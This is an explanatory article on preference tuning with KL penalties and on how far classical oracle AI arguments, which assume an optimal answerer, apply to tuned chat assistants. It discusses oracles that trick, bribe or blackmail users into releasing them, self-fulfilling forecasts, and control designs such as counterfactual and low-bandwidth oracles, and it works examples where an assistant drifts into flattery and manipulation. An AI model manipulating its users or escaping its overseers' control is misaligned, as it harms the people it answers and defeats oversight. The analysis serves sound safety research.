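# Limited optimization in preference tuning and the optimal-policy assumption of oracle AI arguments

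## What is an oracle AI, and how is a chat assistant tuned on preferences?

An oracle AI is an AI system that can only answer questions. A person asks it a question, reads the reply and decides what to do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name, according to *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom examined ways of controlling such a system. They were concerned with superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human, which would have great power to steer the future toward goals that might be flawed. Limiting such a system to answering questions seems to remove much of that power.

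*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, compares oracles with "genies", which try to carry out their owners' wishes, and "sovereigns", which act on their own goals. Genies and sovereigns would both be plainly dangerous at superhuman ability. An oracle appears more benign, although its owner could still use the answers for selfish or destructive ends. The forum post *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research* also defends oracles on grounds of enforcement. A rule that an AI may do nothing except put pixels on a screen is simple, and outside auditors have at least a chance of verifying it, whereas a rule that an AI must have "low impact" requires someone to decide how low is low enough. The same post concedes that the technical barrier between an oracle and a free-acting system is probably not that high.

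The worry is that people act on an oracle's answers, so a system that selects answers also selects, to some degree, what happens next. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) gives a toy case in which an oracle forecasts company profits, investors and customers react to the forecast, and the actual profit comes to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company headed for a profit of 6 ends up with 7.8 if the oracle announces 6. The forecast that comes true is 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5, and it comes true only because the oracle announced it. This effect requires no malice and not much intelligence. In more alarming cases, which do require intelligence, a capable system with something to gain from its readers' behavior might trick, bribe or blackmail them. The paper models the extreme case as a reward-maximizing agent with at least one available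 answer that leads to its release.

A chat assistant fits the definition of an oracle as long as it only exchanges text with a user. Many assistants now also call tools and run code, and to that extent they are not oracles. But the developers of a chat assistant began with a model of text and adjusted it in stages, rather than writing down a reward and solving for the answerer that scores best under it.

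### From predicting text to answering questions

The first stage is pretraining, which adjusts a neural network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text, much of it from the web. The pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of a model that receives "What is the capital of France?" and continues with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy.

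This model is already a policy in the technical sense, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer to a given question. The network gives a probability for each possible next token, and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a reply gives the probability of the whole reply. The probability that policy π gives to answer y when the question is x is usually written π(y | x). Every later stage starts from such a policy and shifts probability from some answers to others.

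The next step is fine-tuning on demonstrations. The standard example is still InstructGPT, whose training methods OpenAI later used for ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors to write good replies, then trained the pretrained model GPT-3 to imitate such replies on about 13,000 prompts. The training objective is still to predict the next token, as in pretraining, but the text now consists of questions followed by good answers. The result is an instruction-tuned model, which answers when someone asks it something.

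Practitioners mostly use "base model" to mean the pretrained model, but in discussions of how far tuning moves a model, it means the model from which tuning starts and distance is measured. For InstructGPT's last stage, that was the instruction-tuned model. The distinction matters because a policy can be close to the instruction-tuned model but much further from the pretrained one.

### Turning judgments into a score

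Demonstrations are expensive, and people often find it easier to judge an answer than to write one. So the third stage, where preference tuning begins, collects comparisons. For each of 33,000 prompts, Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank between four and nine replies from best to worst. A ranking of nine replies contains 36 pairwise comparisons. Any two labelers picked the same winner about 73% of the time.

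A second network, the reward model, then learns to predict these choices. A reward is simply a number that scores an answer to a question, and the reward model (written r) produces one for any question and answer. The usual way to connect scores with choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the probability that a judge prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ depend only on the difference between their scores:

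$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, the reward model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labelers' recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so a single score has no meaning by itself, and adding ten points to every score changes no prediction. Ouyang and colleagues found that reward models predicted the preferred answer 69.6% of the time for labelers whose choices were not used in training, and 72.4% of the time for labelers who had supplied the training data. Labelers agreed with one another at roughly the same rate.

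The reward model is a proxy for what its builders care about. The score that represents true quality is called the gold reward. With real users, nobody observes the gold reward, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) stipulates in its formal set-up. Builders have only the proxy, which is fitted to a finite number of comparisons. Experimenters can get around this by building their own gold reward. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, generated 100,000 comparisons from its scores, and fitted smaller proxies to those comparisons. They could then measure both scores for any answer.

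This design measures how far a proxy departs from its judge but not how far the judge departs from the truth, and the second gap may be larger. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) point out in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that reward models learn from human approval, and that people can approve of a confident answer that is wrong. They cite one experiment in which evaluators with no time limit missed more than half of the critical errors in model-written summaries. Lambert adds that paid labelers in a controlled setting may not want what the eventual users want.

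### Optimizing against the score

Once developers have a reward model, they can train the policy to give answers that score well. InstructGPT's developers did this with reinforcement learning, a family of methods that adjust a policy according to the scores its outputs receive. The instruction-tuned model receives a prompt and generates an answer, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm (here proximal policy optimization, or PPO) changes the network's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Ouyang and colleagues ran this process on 31,000 prompts, which needed no human labels because the reward model scored the answers. Labelers preferred the largest finished model's replies 85% of the time when comparing them with GPT-3's.

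In InstructGPT's set-up, an episode ends when the response is scored, which matters for the comparison with oracles. The reward therefore doesn't reflect what the user says next or does with the answer, except to the extent that the labelers' judgments already did. Developers can also train on whole conversations, where this is less true.

Best-of-n sampling is cruder and changes no parameters. The model generates n answers to the same question, and the user sees only the one the reward model scores highest. The pressure toward high scores grows with n. Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model and adjusts the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Lambert describes it as solving the same optimization problem with fewer components. The questions about proxies still apply to DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment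 Algorithms* (2024) tracks DPO and related methods by their distance from a reference model, as Gao and colleagues do for reinforcement learning.

All three methods raise expected reward, which is the average score of a policy's answers, weighted by their probability. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected reward. If only the reward model's score counts, an optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer to each question, or spreads it over the answers that tie for first place. It does this regardless of how likely those answers were under the pretrained model.

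### Measuring and charging for distance

In practice developers seldom let the score be all that counts. They also watch, and usually charge for, the distance between the tuned policy and the base model. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a question x, a tuned policy π and a base model π₀, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

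The divergence is calculated by sampling answers from the tuned policy, taking the logarithm of how many times more probable tuning has made each one, and averaging the results. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when tuning leaves every answer's probability unchanged and positive otherwise. It is not a distance in the everyday sense, because swapping the tuned and original policies generally changes the result.

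Suppose a question has just two possible answers, one plain and one flattering, and the base model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If tuning moves both probabilities to 0.5, the tuned model's divergence from the base model is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1) ≈ −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 nats. A policy that always gave the flattering answer would have a divergence of log(1/0.1) ≈ 2.30 nats.

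Gao and colleagues calculate the divergence for best-of-n with the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 1.8 nats for the best of 16 answers and about 10 for the best of 60,000. Reinforcement learning has no such formula, so its divergence must be estimated. In their experiments, reinforcement learning also required far more divergence than best-of-n for a comparable effect. Divergence is therefore a reasonably good way to compare runs of the same method, but a rather poor way to compare different methods.

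The penalized objective combines the two quantities. Training looks for the policy that maximizes expected reward minus a charge for each nat:

$$\max_\pi \;\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

averaged over the questions in the training set. The number β sets the price. Say that the reward model gives the plain answer 0 and the flattering answer 1. The three policies from the example then compare as follows.

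| Policy | Chance of flattering answer | Expected reward | KL (nats) | Objective at β = 0.5 | Objective at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Halfway | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Always flatters | 1.0 | 1.00 | 2.30 | −0.15 | 0.77 |

With no penalty the last policy wins. At a price of 0.5 per nat it does worst of the three, below even the untouched base model, and at 0.1 it is back on top. The reward model's scores are the same throughout. (None of these three is the exact best policy at either price; the penalized problem has a solution of its own, which depends on the base model's probabilities as well as on the scores.)

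Ouyang and colleagues applied the penalty at each token, based on divergence from the instruction-tuned model, to reduce overoptimization, in which the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward falls. In one variant, they also mixed in further training on pretraining text. An alternative to the penalty is a KL budget, a fixed limit on the total divergence, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* formulates the problem this way. Stopping training early also limits how far the policy moves, with or without a penalty.

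Training has gained stages since InstructGPT. In the September 2026 edition of his book, Lambert treats preference tuning as one part of a longer sequence that also includes reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and merging several specialist models into one. The preference stage still uses a proxy for human judgment and starts from a model that already answers questions.

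The classical arguments about oracle AI start from a reward and the answers that would earn the most of it, and end with the conclusion that the system will give those answers. This inference is sound almost by definition if the policy is optimal under that reward. A preference-tuned assistant is a pretrained model that a limited amount of training has moved some number of nats, often with a penalty per nat, and it may score far below the maximum on its own reward model. An argument about the best possible answerer may therefore not describe it.

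## Where do the oracle arguments assume an optimal answerer?

The assumption is easiest to find in Armstrong and O'Rourke's decision model of an oracle that could escape. After being asked a question, the oracle must choose one output from the set {o₁, o₂, …, oₙ, e}. Each o is an ordinary answer, after which the episode ends. The output e eventually leads people to release the oracle, which gives it strictly more reward than any other outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke conclude that "any intelligent Oracle" in this position will choose e.

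The expected reward of a policy π in this model is

$$V(\pi) = \pi(e)\,r(e) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi(o_i)\,r(o_i)$$

Giving any probability to an ordinary answer lowers the expected reward below r(e), so the only optimal policy outputs e with probability 1. Persuasion and human weakness enter the argument only through the premise that e exists. Calling the oracle "intelligent" adds two more premises: that it knows which output is e, and that it picks the output with the highest reward. A system could satisfy the first without satisfying the second.

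A policy that is merely close to optimal also has to choose e, but it has to be very close. Let Δ be the gap between r(e) and the reward of the best ordinary answer, and let ε be the amount by which a policy falls short of the maximum expected reward. Probability on ordinary answers costs at least Δ per unit, and therefore

$$\pi(e) \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{\Delta}$$

Suppose release gives a reward of 1 and the best ordinary answer gives 0.9. A policy that earns 0.98 on average must choose e at least 80% of the time, but a policy can earn 0.9, or 90% of the maximum, without ever choosing e. A policy that earns 0.9 might still choose e, but its reward is no reason to expect that.

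Armstrong and O'Rourke know that their model is pessimistic. They assume an arbitrarily superintelligent oracle because nobody can say how powerful AI systems will become, how easily people can be manipulated through text or how careful users will be. They reason that a solution to the hardest case also gives an assurance of safety in the easier ones.

Testing a safety design against an optimal oracle is sensible, but a failed test does not show that the design would be dangerous with a weaker oracle. Nor does a passed test show that it would be safe with a weaker one, if safety depends on the oracle having nothing to gain. An optimal policy avoids an answer that earns no reward, while a weakly trained policy may give that answer because it was probable before training began. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) similarly caution in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that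 a behavior may still occur incidentally after the incentive for it is removed. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest that weak manipulative oracles already exist in some sense, as news aggregators that reinforce their readers' views.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

Another classical worry does not require the oracle to escape. If an oracle is rewarded for correct forecasts, it can earn reward with a forecast that causes the event it predicts. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a respected question-answering system that predicts a company will go bankrupt within a week. Investors then lose confidence, the company fails, and the forecast is scored as accurate.

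Forecasters normally work under a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives the best expected score to an honest forecast. Under squared error, for example, an oracle that announces o when the true value is F scores −(F − o)², so its best announcement is the expected value of F. This guarantee holds only if the announcement does not affect F. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) models such an effect with a function φ, where announcing a probability p makes the true probability φ(p), and shows that strictly proper rules then fail to deter a forecaster from manipulating the outcome.

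Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call a forecast a fixed point if it still matches the forecaster's beliefs after it is made public. They find that the forecast with the highest expected score is generally not a fixed point, and in their toy simulations the error was often greater than 5–10%. For yes-or-no questions on which the forecaster has limited influence, they can design scoring rules that bring that forecast arbitrarily close to a fixed point. They show that no such rule exists for questions with more than two outcomes.

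There may also be several fixed points. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, and whose investors also read the answer. Announcing 0.1 makes 0.1 true, and announcing 0.9 makes 0.9 true. 0.8 is also a fixed point, but an unstable one. Under squared error, a fixed point at p has an expected loss of p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for 0.1 and 0.9 and 0.16 for 0.8. An oracle that compares these scores will avoid 0.8 but has no reason to prefer 0.9 to 0.1, although the startup will probably succeed in one case and fail in the other. Heitzig worries that any rule for picking among fixed points lets a capable system make a decision about the founder's world that she never delegated to it. He proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities, determined in advance by a mathematical rule,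 so that it doesn't choose among them.

The discussion so far describes an oracle that considers the possible announcements, predicts how people would react to each and chooses the best. Oesterheld and colleagues also examine a weaker notion of optimality, performative stability, which requires only that a forecast be the best response to the outcomes it brings about. This notion does favor fixed points, and a learner can reach one by repeatedly moving its forecast toward what it last observed. In the startup example, such a learner would drift down to 0.1 if it began a little below 0.8 and up to 0.9 if it began a little above. Either way, it would influence the founder's prospects without having compared the two outcomes.

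### The counterfactual oracle and the low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke propose two designs meant to stay safe even with an optimal oracle inside. The counterfactual oracle earns reward only when nobody reads its answer. Occasionally, at random, an "erasure" hides the answer from people and sends it to an automated system, which waits for the real outcome and scores the answer against it. In all other episodes the oracle receives zero reward and shuts down, and only afterwards do people read what it wrote. The reward is

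$$R = I_E \cdot S(F, o)$$

where I_E is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 if it does not, and S is a proper scoring rule. The best announcement is then E(F | E), the expected value of F given that nobody sees the forecast. The output e has lost its appeal, because during an erasure nobody reads it, and at other times release pays nothing.

The design requires an automated scorer that resists manipulation and can find out the right answer. If someone asks whether a medical treatment works, for example, an erasure is useful only if somebody then tests the treatment. Users also must not put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, because the first oracle might anticipate this and forecast a world in which people have read the second oracle's answer.

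Heitzig objects that the counterfactual answer describes a world in which nobody reads it, when in fact the person who asked has read it. The objection is strongest where people's reactions matter most, as with the startup. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) keeps the counterfactual premise but moves the erasures into the oracle's internal model, where people always see a blank screen. This avoids erasing real answers, but the learning system then has to predict reactions to a blank screen that real users never see. Holtman suggests learning from episodes in which people received answers to unrelated questions.

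The low-bandwidth oracle can choose only from a fixed list of answers that its designers believe to be safe. The shortest list is yes or no. A longer one might contain every message below some length, if the designers can estimate the length at which a message becomes dangerous. The oracle's objective must also cover only its next answer, since a series of harmless messages could add up to a harmful one. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider splitting a question with 1,024 possible answers between two oracles that supply five bits each. If the designers cannot check one half of the answer before seeing the other, each oracle could deliver part of a message that frees them both.

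People always read these answers, so forecasts can still be self-fulfilling. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the same after it is announced.

The two designs depend on optimality to different degrees. If e is missing from the list, no policy can choose it, whether optimal, half-trained or random. The counterfactual oracle can still produce e, and its design relies on the reward to discourage this. That works only as far as training has made the policy responsive to the reward.

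Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the counterfactual design on 26 fictional companies with the partly self-confirming profits described earlier. When nobody saw the forecast, company number i made a profit of 26 − i. The oracle was a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons. Its only input was the company's identity, and it learned only from erased episodes. Its squared error on those episodes went to zero. The error stayed above zero on episodes where people read the forecast, as the design implies, because announcing the undisturbed profit changes the actual profit.

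Training fits this network's forecast to a profit that the forecast could not have affected, and the network has no output corresponding to e. The experiment confirms that the design elicits the counterfactual forecast, but it provides no evidence that a powerful optimizer would stop manipulating people under the same reward, or that this network would have manipulated anyone without that reward.

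Training the same kind of network on the episodes that people did read would also have produced a kind of influence. For the company headed for a profit of 6, refitting to each observed profit would move the forecast step by step toward the self-confirming 10.5. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) similarly describes a system trained on independently produced labels as acting, once deployed, as if its answer has no effect on the outcome, whether or not it does. Such a system can change the world a good deal without ever choosing an answer for the change it causes.

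### How influence diagrams define an incentive

A causal influence diagram is a more general way to state these arguments. It is a graph with nodes for the system's decision, its reward and other relevant facts, and with arrows for causal effects. For an ordinary oracle, one path runs from the answer to the state of the world and on to the reward. In the 2019 paper on understanding agent incentives, Everitt and colleagues define an intervention incentive on a variable X by asking whether the system could do better if it also controlled X:

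$$\max_{\pi,\,c} V^{\pi,c} \;>\; \max_{\pi'} V^{\pi'}$$

Here V is expected reward and c is any new rule for how X responds to its causes. Both sides of the inequality are maxima over all policies, so it doesn't refer to the policy developers get from training.

The same authors prove that a diagram permits such an incentive exactly when a directed path runs from X to the reward after any information that an optimal decision can ignore is deleted. They use this to explain why the counterfactual oracle never has both the incentive and the ability to influence the world. When people read the answer, the reward is fixed at zero, which removes the arrow from the world to the reward, and when nobody reads it, there is no arrow from the answer to the world.

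Under this definition, a system can have an intervention incentive on something it cannot affect, such as the strength of gravity. To avoid this, *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) introduced the instrumental control incentive, which requires X to lie on a path from the decision to the reward. The test keeps an optimal policy's answer fixed but gives X the value it would have had under some other answer. If the expected reward changes, the answer earns reward partly through X. The system has the incentive only if this is true for every optimal policy.

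One example is a recommender that earns reward for clicks. Its posts change users' opinions, and those opinions affect later clicks, so the diagram permits an incentive to control those opinions. Rewarding the recommender for clicks predicted by a separate model of the original users would remove the path from the changed opinions to the reward.

These methods need only the structure of the problem, which designers often know before they build anything. But they cannot compare the strength of different incentives, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge of their own results in *Agent Incentives*. A path through the user's opinions looks the same on the graph whether it adds a thousandth of the reward or most of it. An optimal policy will take either gain if nothing offsets it, but for a policy with limited training, the size of the gain may determine whether it learns the behavior at all.

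The 2019 paper on understanding incentives assumes perfect rationality throughout. It acknowledges that this assumption is almost always unrealistic, but defends it on the grounds that rational behavior is an important limit point of increasing intelligence. Theorems about optimal policies seeking power rest on a similar idealization. But intelligence and optimization against a particular reward are separate quantities. Developers can pretrain a much larger model, give it the same modest amount of preference tuning and get a far more capable system that is no closer to the maximum of its reward model. The limit-point defense applies to that system only if greater capability also brings it closer to the maximum.

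Other definitions start from the policy a system actually has. *The Reasons that Agents Act*, a 2024 paper on intention and instrumental goals, repeats the definition of a control incentive, including its requirement about all optimal policies. It also discusses a definition of intention that compares a given policy with an alternative. That comparison makes sense for any trained system, even one far from optimal.

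### Three readings of an incentive claim

"The oracle has an incentive to manipulate its users" can therefore mean several things.

It may be a ranking of behaviors by reward, in which some manipulative answer scores higher than the honest ones. This ranking depends on the reward and the setting, and it holds even if nobody ever trains a system. In the escape model, e ranks above every o by assumption.

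It may describe a direction of training pressure, meaning that training on this reward tends to make the manipulative answer more probable. In the simplest case, one adjustable number θ sets the probability of each answer relative to the others, and expected reward changes with the number for answer y at the rate

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial \theta_y} = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - V(\pi)\big)$$

This is positive for any answer that has nonzero probability and beats the policy's current average, so training pushes e's probability up long before the policy is near optimal. The push is also proportional to the answer's current probability. If e starts at one in a billion, a run that samples a million answers will almost certainly never produce it. But real networks share parameters across answers, so rewarding common answers can also raise the probability of similar but rarer answers. For example,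 rewarding mild flattery may make stronger flattery more likely. Experiments are needed to measure how much this happens.

The claim may instead be a prediction that the finished system will manipulate people. Only this reading requires near-optimality, because the prediction is based on the reward alone. For the escape model, the bound on π(e) shows that the shortfall must be smaller than the gap Δ. Someone who has watched an assistant flatter its users can predict more flattery without assuming anything about optimality.

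Krueger and colleagues draw similar distinctions. They call an incentive present if a behavior would improve performance, revealed if the learner would come to perform the behavior more often than chance given enough capacity and training, and pursued if the learner actually performs it. "Revealed" describes the result of long training, so it is not quite the same as the direction of pressure at a given moment, but it also separates what the reward favors from what the system does.

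Their experiments show that a learner's behavior can depend heavily on the training method, even when the reward stays the same. In one test, a learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting gains it half a point now but loses it a full point on the next round. The designers want a short-sighted learner that defects, because one that sacrifices present reward has begun to exploit its influence on the future. With ordinary short-sighted training, learners almost never acted on the long-term incentive to cooperate. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, the learners often cooperated. A comparable test with a simple forecaster showed the same pattern.

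Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, was an exception. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time, even though the researchers had set it to ignore future reward and had not added a population. Its present and previous moves tended to match, so it overestimated the value of cooperating. A system can therefore act in ways that increase long-run reward without optimizing for it.

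The same researchers simulated a news recommender whose choices altered its users' interests. At the same accuracy, population-based training changed those interests more than ordinary training did in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, and less in recommenders below that level. These systems are very small and the thresholds will not carry over to language models, but they show that an incentive can be present throughout and affect behavior only in the stronger learners.

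### What is rewarded, and how hard

Preference-tuned assistants differ from the classical oracle in two ways that are easy to confuse, the first of which is the source of the reward. The oracle in the bankruptcy example earns reward from a later event, so its diagram has a path from the answer to the reward through the world. A preference-tuned assistant earns reward from a judgment of its text. In a set-up like InstructGPT's, nothing the user does next can raise that score, so the diagram has no such path and the assistant has no incentive to make a forecast come true.

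The change of reward also creates an incentive to produce text that the judge approves of, whether or not it is true. Everitt and colleagues include arrangements of this kind in their survey of safety frameworks. In debate, two systems argue and the one that convinces the user earns the reward, so nobody has to wait a hundred years to find out whether climate advice was sound before rewarding it. In their diagram of reward modeling, human feedback on the system's earlier behavior trains the model that scores its later behavior. If developers collect new comparisons in this way during tuning, an answer that misleads a rater can raise the score of similar answers later. A frozen reward model prevents this, but its scores still contain the original raters' errors.

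Researchers can study this difference without settling how well a system optimizes. *MONA* (2025), short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, uses the path criterion to compare ordinary reinforcement learning with training in which each action earns only its immediate reward and an overseer's approval. The ordinary learner has a control incentive on every later state and reward, while the myopic learner has one only on the state and rewards of the current step. This result concerns which variables can matter to an optimal policy, and it holds regardless of how long training lasts.

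The other respect is how hard training pushes toward the answers the reward ranks highest, which can vary while the reward stays fixed. Developers could tune an assistant on raters' judgments until it nearly always gave the highest-scoring text. The escape model would then apply again with a different e, perhaps a confident falsehood that the reward model scores above every honest reply. Developers could also train an oracle on real outcomes so lightly that it still answered much like its base model. A KL penalty affects this second respect because it changes which policy is optimal but not how the reward model ranks answers.

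## What does a KL penalty make the best policy do?

The optimal policy under a KL penalty has an exact formula. For each question x, it takes the base model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by an exponential function of the reward, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

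Here π₀ is again the model before tuning. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, call this result well known and describe π* as a "tilted" distribution. The reward shifts π₀'s probabilities toward answers that score well, without removing the others.

### Where the formula comes from

The derivation is short, and both *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) and Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, give versions of it. Taking logarithms of the formula and solving for the reward gives

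$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Now put the right-hand side in place of the reward in the penalized objective. The base model's probabilities cancel, and for any policy π

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) \;=\; \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

Z(x) does not depend on π, so maximizing the objective means minimizing the divergence between π and π*. The divergence is zero only when the two are identical, so π* is the unique best policy.

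The equation for the reward also shows why the best policy usually spreads its probability over several answers. Under π*, an answer's reward minus β times the logarithm of how many times more probable tuning has made it equals β log Z(x), which is the same for every answer. Without a penalty, moving probability to a higher-scoring answer always increases the expected reward. With a penalty, the amount subtracted from that answer's reward grows as its probability rises, and at π* no further move would increase the expected reward by more than it increases the penalty.

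DPO is based on the same equation. In the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a judge prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two answers' rewards, and log Z(x) cancels in that difference. Developers can therefore write this chance in terms of the policy's own probabilities and fit the policy directly to the comparisons. *FestDPO* (2026) shows that DPO and penalized reward maximization have the same optimal policy under the Bradley–Terry model. What follows about the optimal policy applies to both.

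### What it costs to make a rare answer likely

For any two answers a and b to the same question, dividing one probability by the other removes Z(x):

$$\frac{\pi^*(a \mid x)}{\pi^*(b \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_0(a \mid x)}{\pi_0(b \mid x)}\; e^{(r(x,a) - r(x,b))/\beta}$$

When β is very large, the exponential factor is close to 1 and the best policy is nearly the base model. As β shrinks toward zero, the factor for a higher-reward answer grows without limit relative to the factor for a lower-reward one, and the probability concentrates on the top-scoring answer. Reward and β affect the best policy only through their ratio, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A published value of β therefore means little without the scale of the reward model's scores.

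Answers with equal rewards keep the same relative probabilities as in the base model at every positive β. In Dymetman's example with pass-or-fail rewards, the base model gives five answers probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, and the first three pass. As β approaches zero, the best policy approaches 0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0 and 0, which is the base model conditioned on passing. With no penalty, every policy that always passes is equally good, including one that always gives the same answer, but even a tiny penalty favors the policy that keeps the base model's proportions.

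In the escape model, suppose again that release gives a reward of 1 and ordinary answers give 0.9, and that the base model outputs e once in a million times. Under this formula, the best policy at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of e by exp(0.1/0.1), or about 2.7, so it outputs e fewer than three times in a million. This policy is still optimal, and e still has the highest reward, but the objective now includes a penalty for making e common, and a reward gap of 0.1 is too small to offset it.

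Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a business plan and the assistant has three possible replies. The accurate reply has a base probability of 0.699999, and the reward model gives it a reward of 1. The flattering reply has a base probability of 0.3 and a reward of 1.5. The manipulative reply has a base probability of one in a million and a reward of 3.

| Penalty β | Accurate | Flattering | Manipulative | Expected reward | KL from base model (nats) |
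|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large (base model) | 0.700 | 0.300 | 0.000001 | 1.15 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.462 | 0.538 | 0.00004 | 1.27 | 0.12 |
| 0.2 | 0.160 | 0.835 | 0.005 | 1.43 | 0.66 |
| 0.12 | 0.019 | 0.518 | 0.463 | 2.19 | 6.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.084 | 0.915 | 2.87 | 12.4 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.00 | 13.8 |

At β = 0.5, tuning makes the manipulative reply 36 times more probable, but a user would still almost never see it and would mainly notice more flattery. Lowering β from 0.2 to 0.1 increases the manipulative reply from one answer in 200 to more than nine in ten. A developer who lowered β in steps and checked a few hundred replies each time could go from a mildly flattering assistant to a manipulative one in a single step.

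The crossover follows from the ratio formula. A rare answer a overtakes a more common answer b when

$$r(x,a) - r(x,b) \;>\; \beta \log\frac{\pi_0(b \mid x)}{\pi_0(a \mid x)}$$

The flattering reply starts out 300,000 times more probable than the manipulative one, and the natural logarithm of 300,000 is 12.6. The manipulative reply has a reward 1.5 higher, so the best policy makes it the more probable of the two once β falls below 1.5/12.6, or about 0.12.

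The penalty therefore sets a price on rare answers, and a large enough reward gap pays it. The price rises slowly with rarity because it depends on a logarithm. If the manipulative reply had a base probability of one in a trillion, a million times less than before, it would still overtake flattery once β fell below about 0.057. Only an answer with a probability of exactly zero is out of reach at every price, and Dymetman notes that standard language models give every sequence of tokens some probability. (A fixed limit on total divergence constrains rare answers differently from a price per nat.)

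*Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds something similar for training on pass/fail checks that are sometimes wrong, with a penalty that measures divergence in the opposite direction. Any positive β prevents the model from giving only bad answers, but their share can come arbitrarily close to 100% as β shrinks.

### The Bayesian reading

The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the strength of the evidence and rescales the result. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula as a Bayesian update in which the base model is the prior, the factor exp(r/β) is the evidence from the reward, and π* is the posterior, or the distribution after the update.

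In the business-plan example, the prior odds are 300,000 to 1 in favor of flattery over manipulation. The manipulative reply leads by 1.5 points of reward, which under the Bradley–Terry model means that a judge would pick it over the flattering one only 82% of the time. At β = 0.5, this lead counts as evidence of about 20 to 1 for manipulation, far too little to overcome the prior. At β = 0.1, the same lead counts as evidence of about 3.3 million to 1, and the posterior odds are about 11 to 1 for manipulation.

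Korbak and colleagues developed this reading partly to explain the penalty's purpose. They point out that without it, the optimal policy would produce only the highest-scoring text, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and training explored every possible text. A language model is supposed to produce varied text, and reward maximization alone does not favor variety. They conclude that reinforcement learning is not a good formal framework for fine-tuning language models, and that developers should think of their task as choosing a target distribution and then approximating it.

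Tuning can therefore go wrong because developers choose a bad target or because they fail to reach a good one. In the example at β = 0.1, the target is bad because it gives manipulation a 91% share, and a better training algorithm would only bring the assistant closer to it. The target can also be described as a Bayesian posterior, but it still maximizes the penalized objective, so an argument about optimal policies applies to it if the argument uses that objective.

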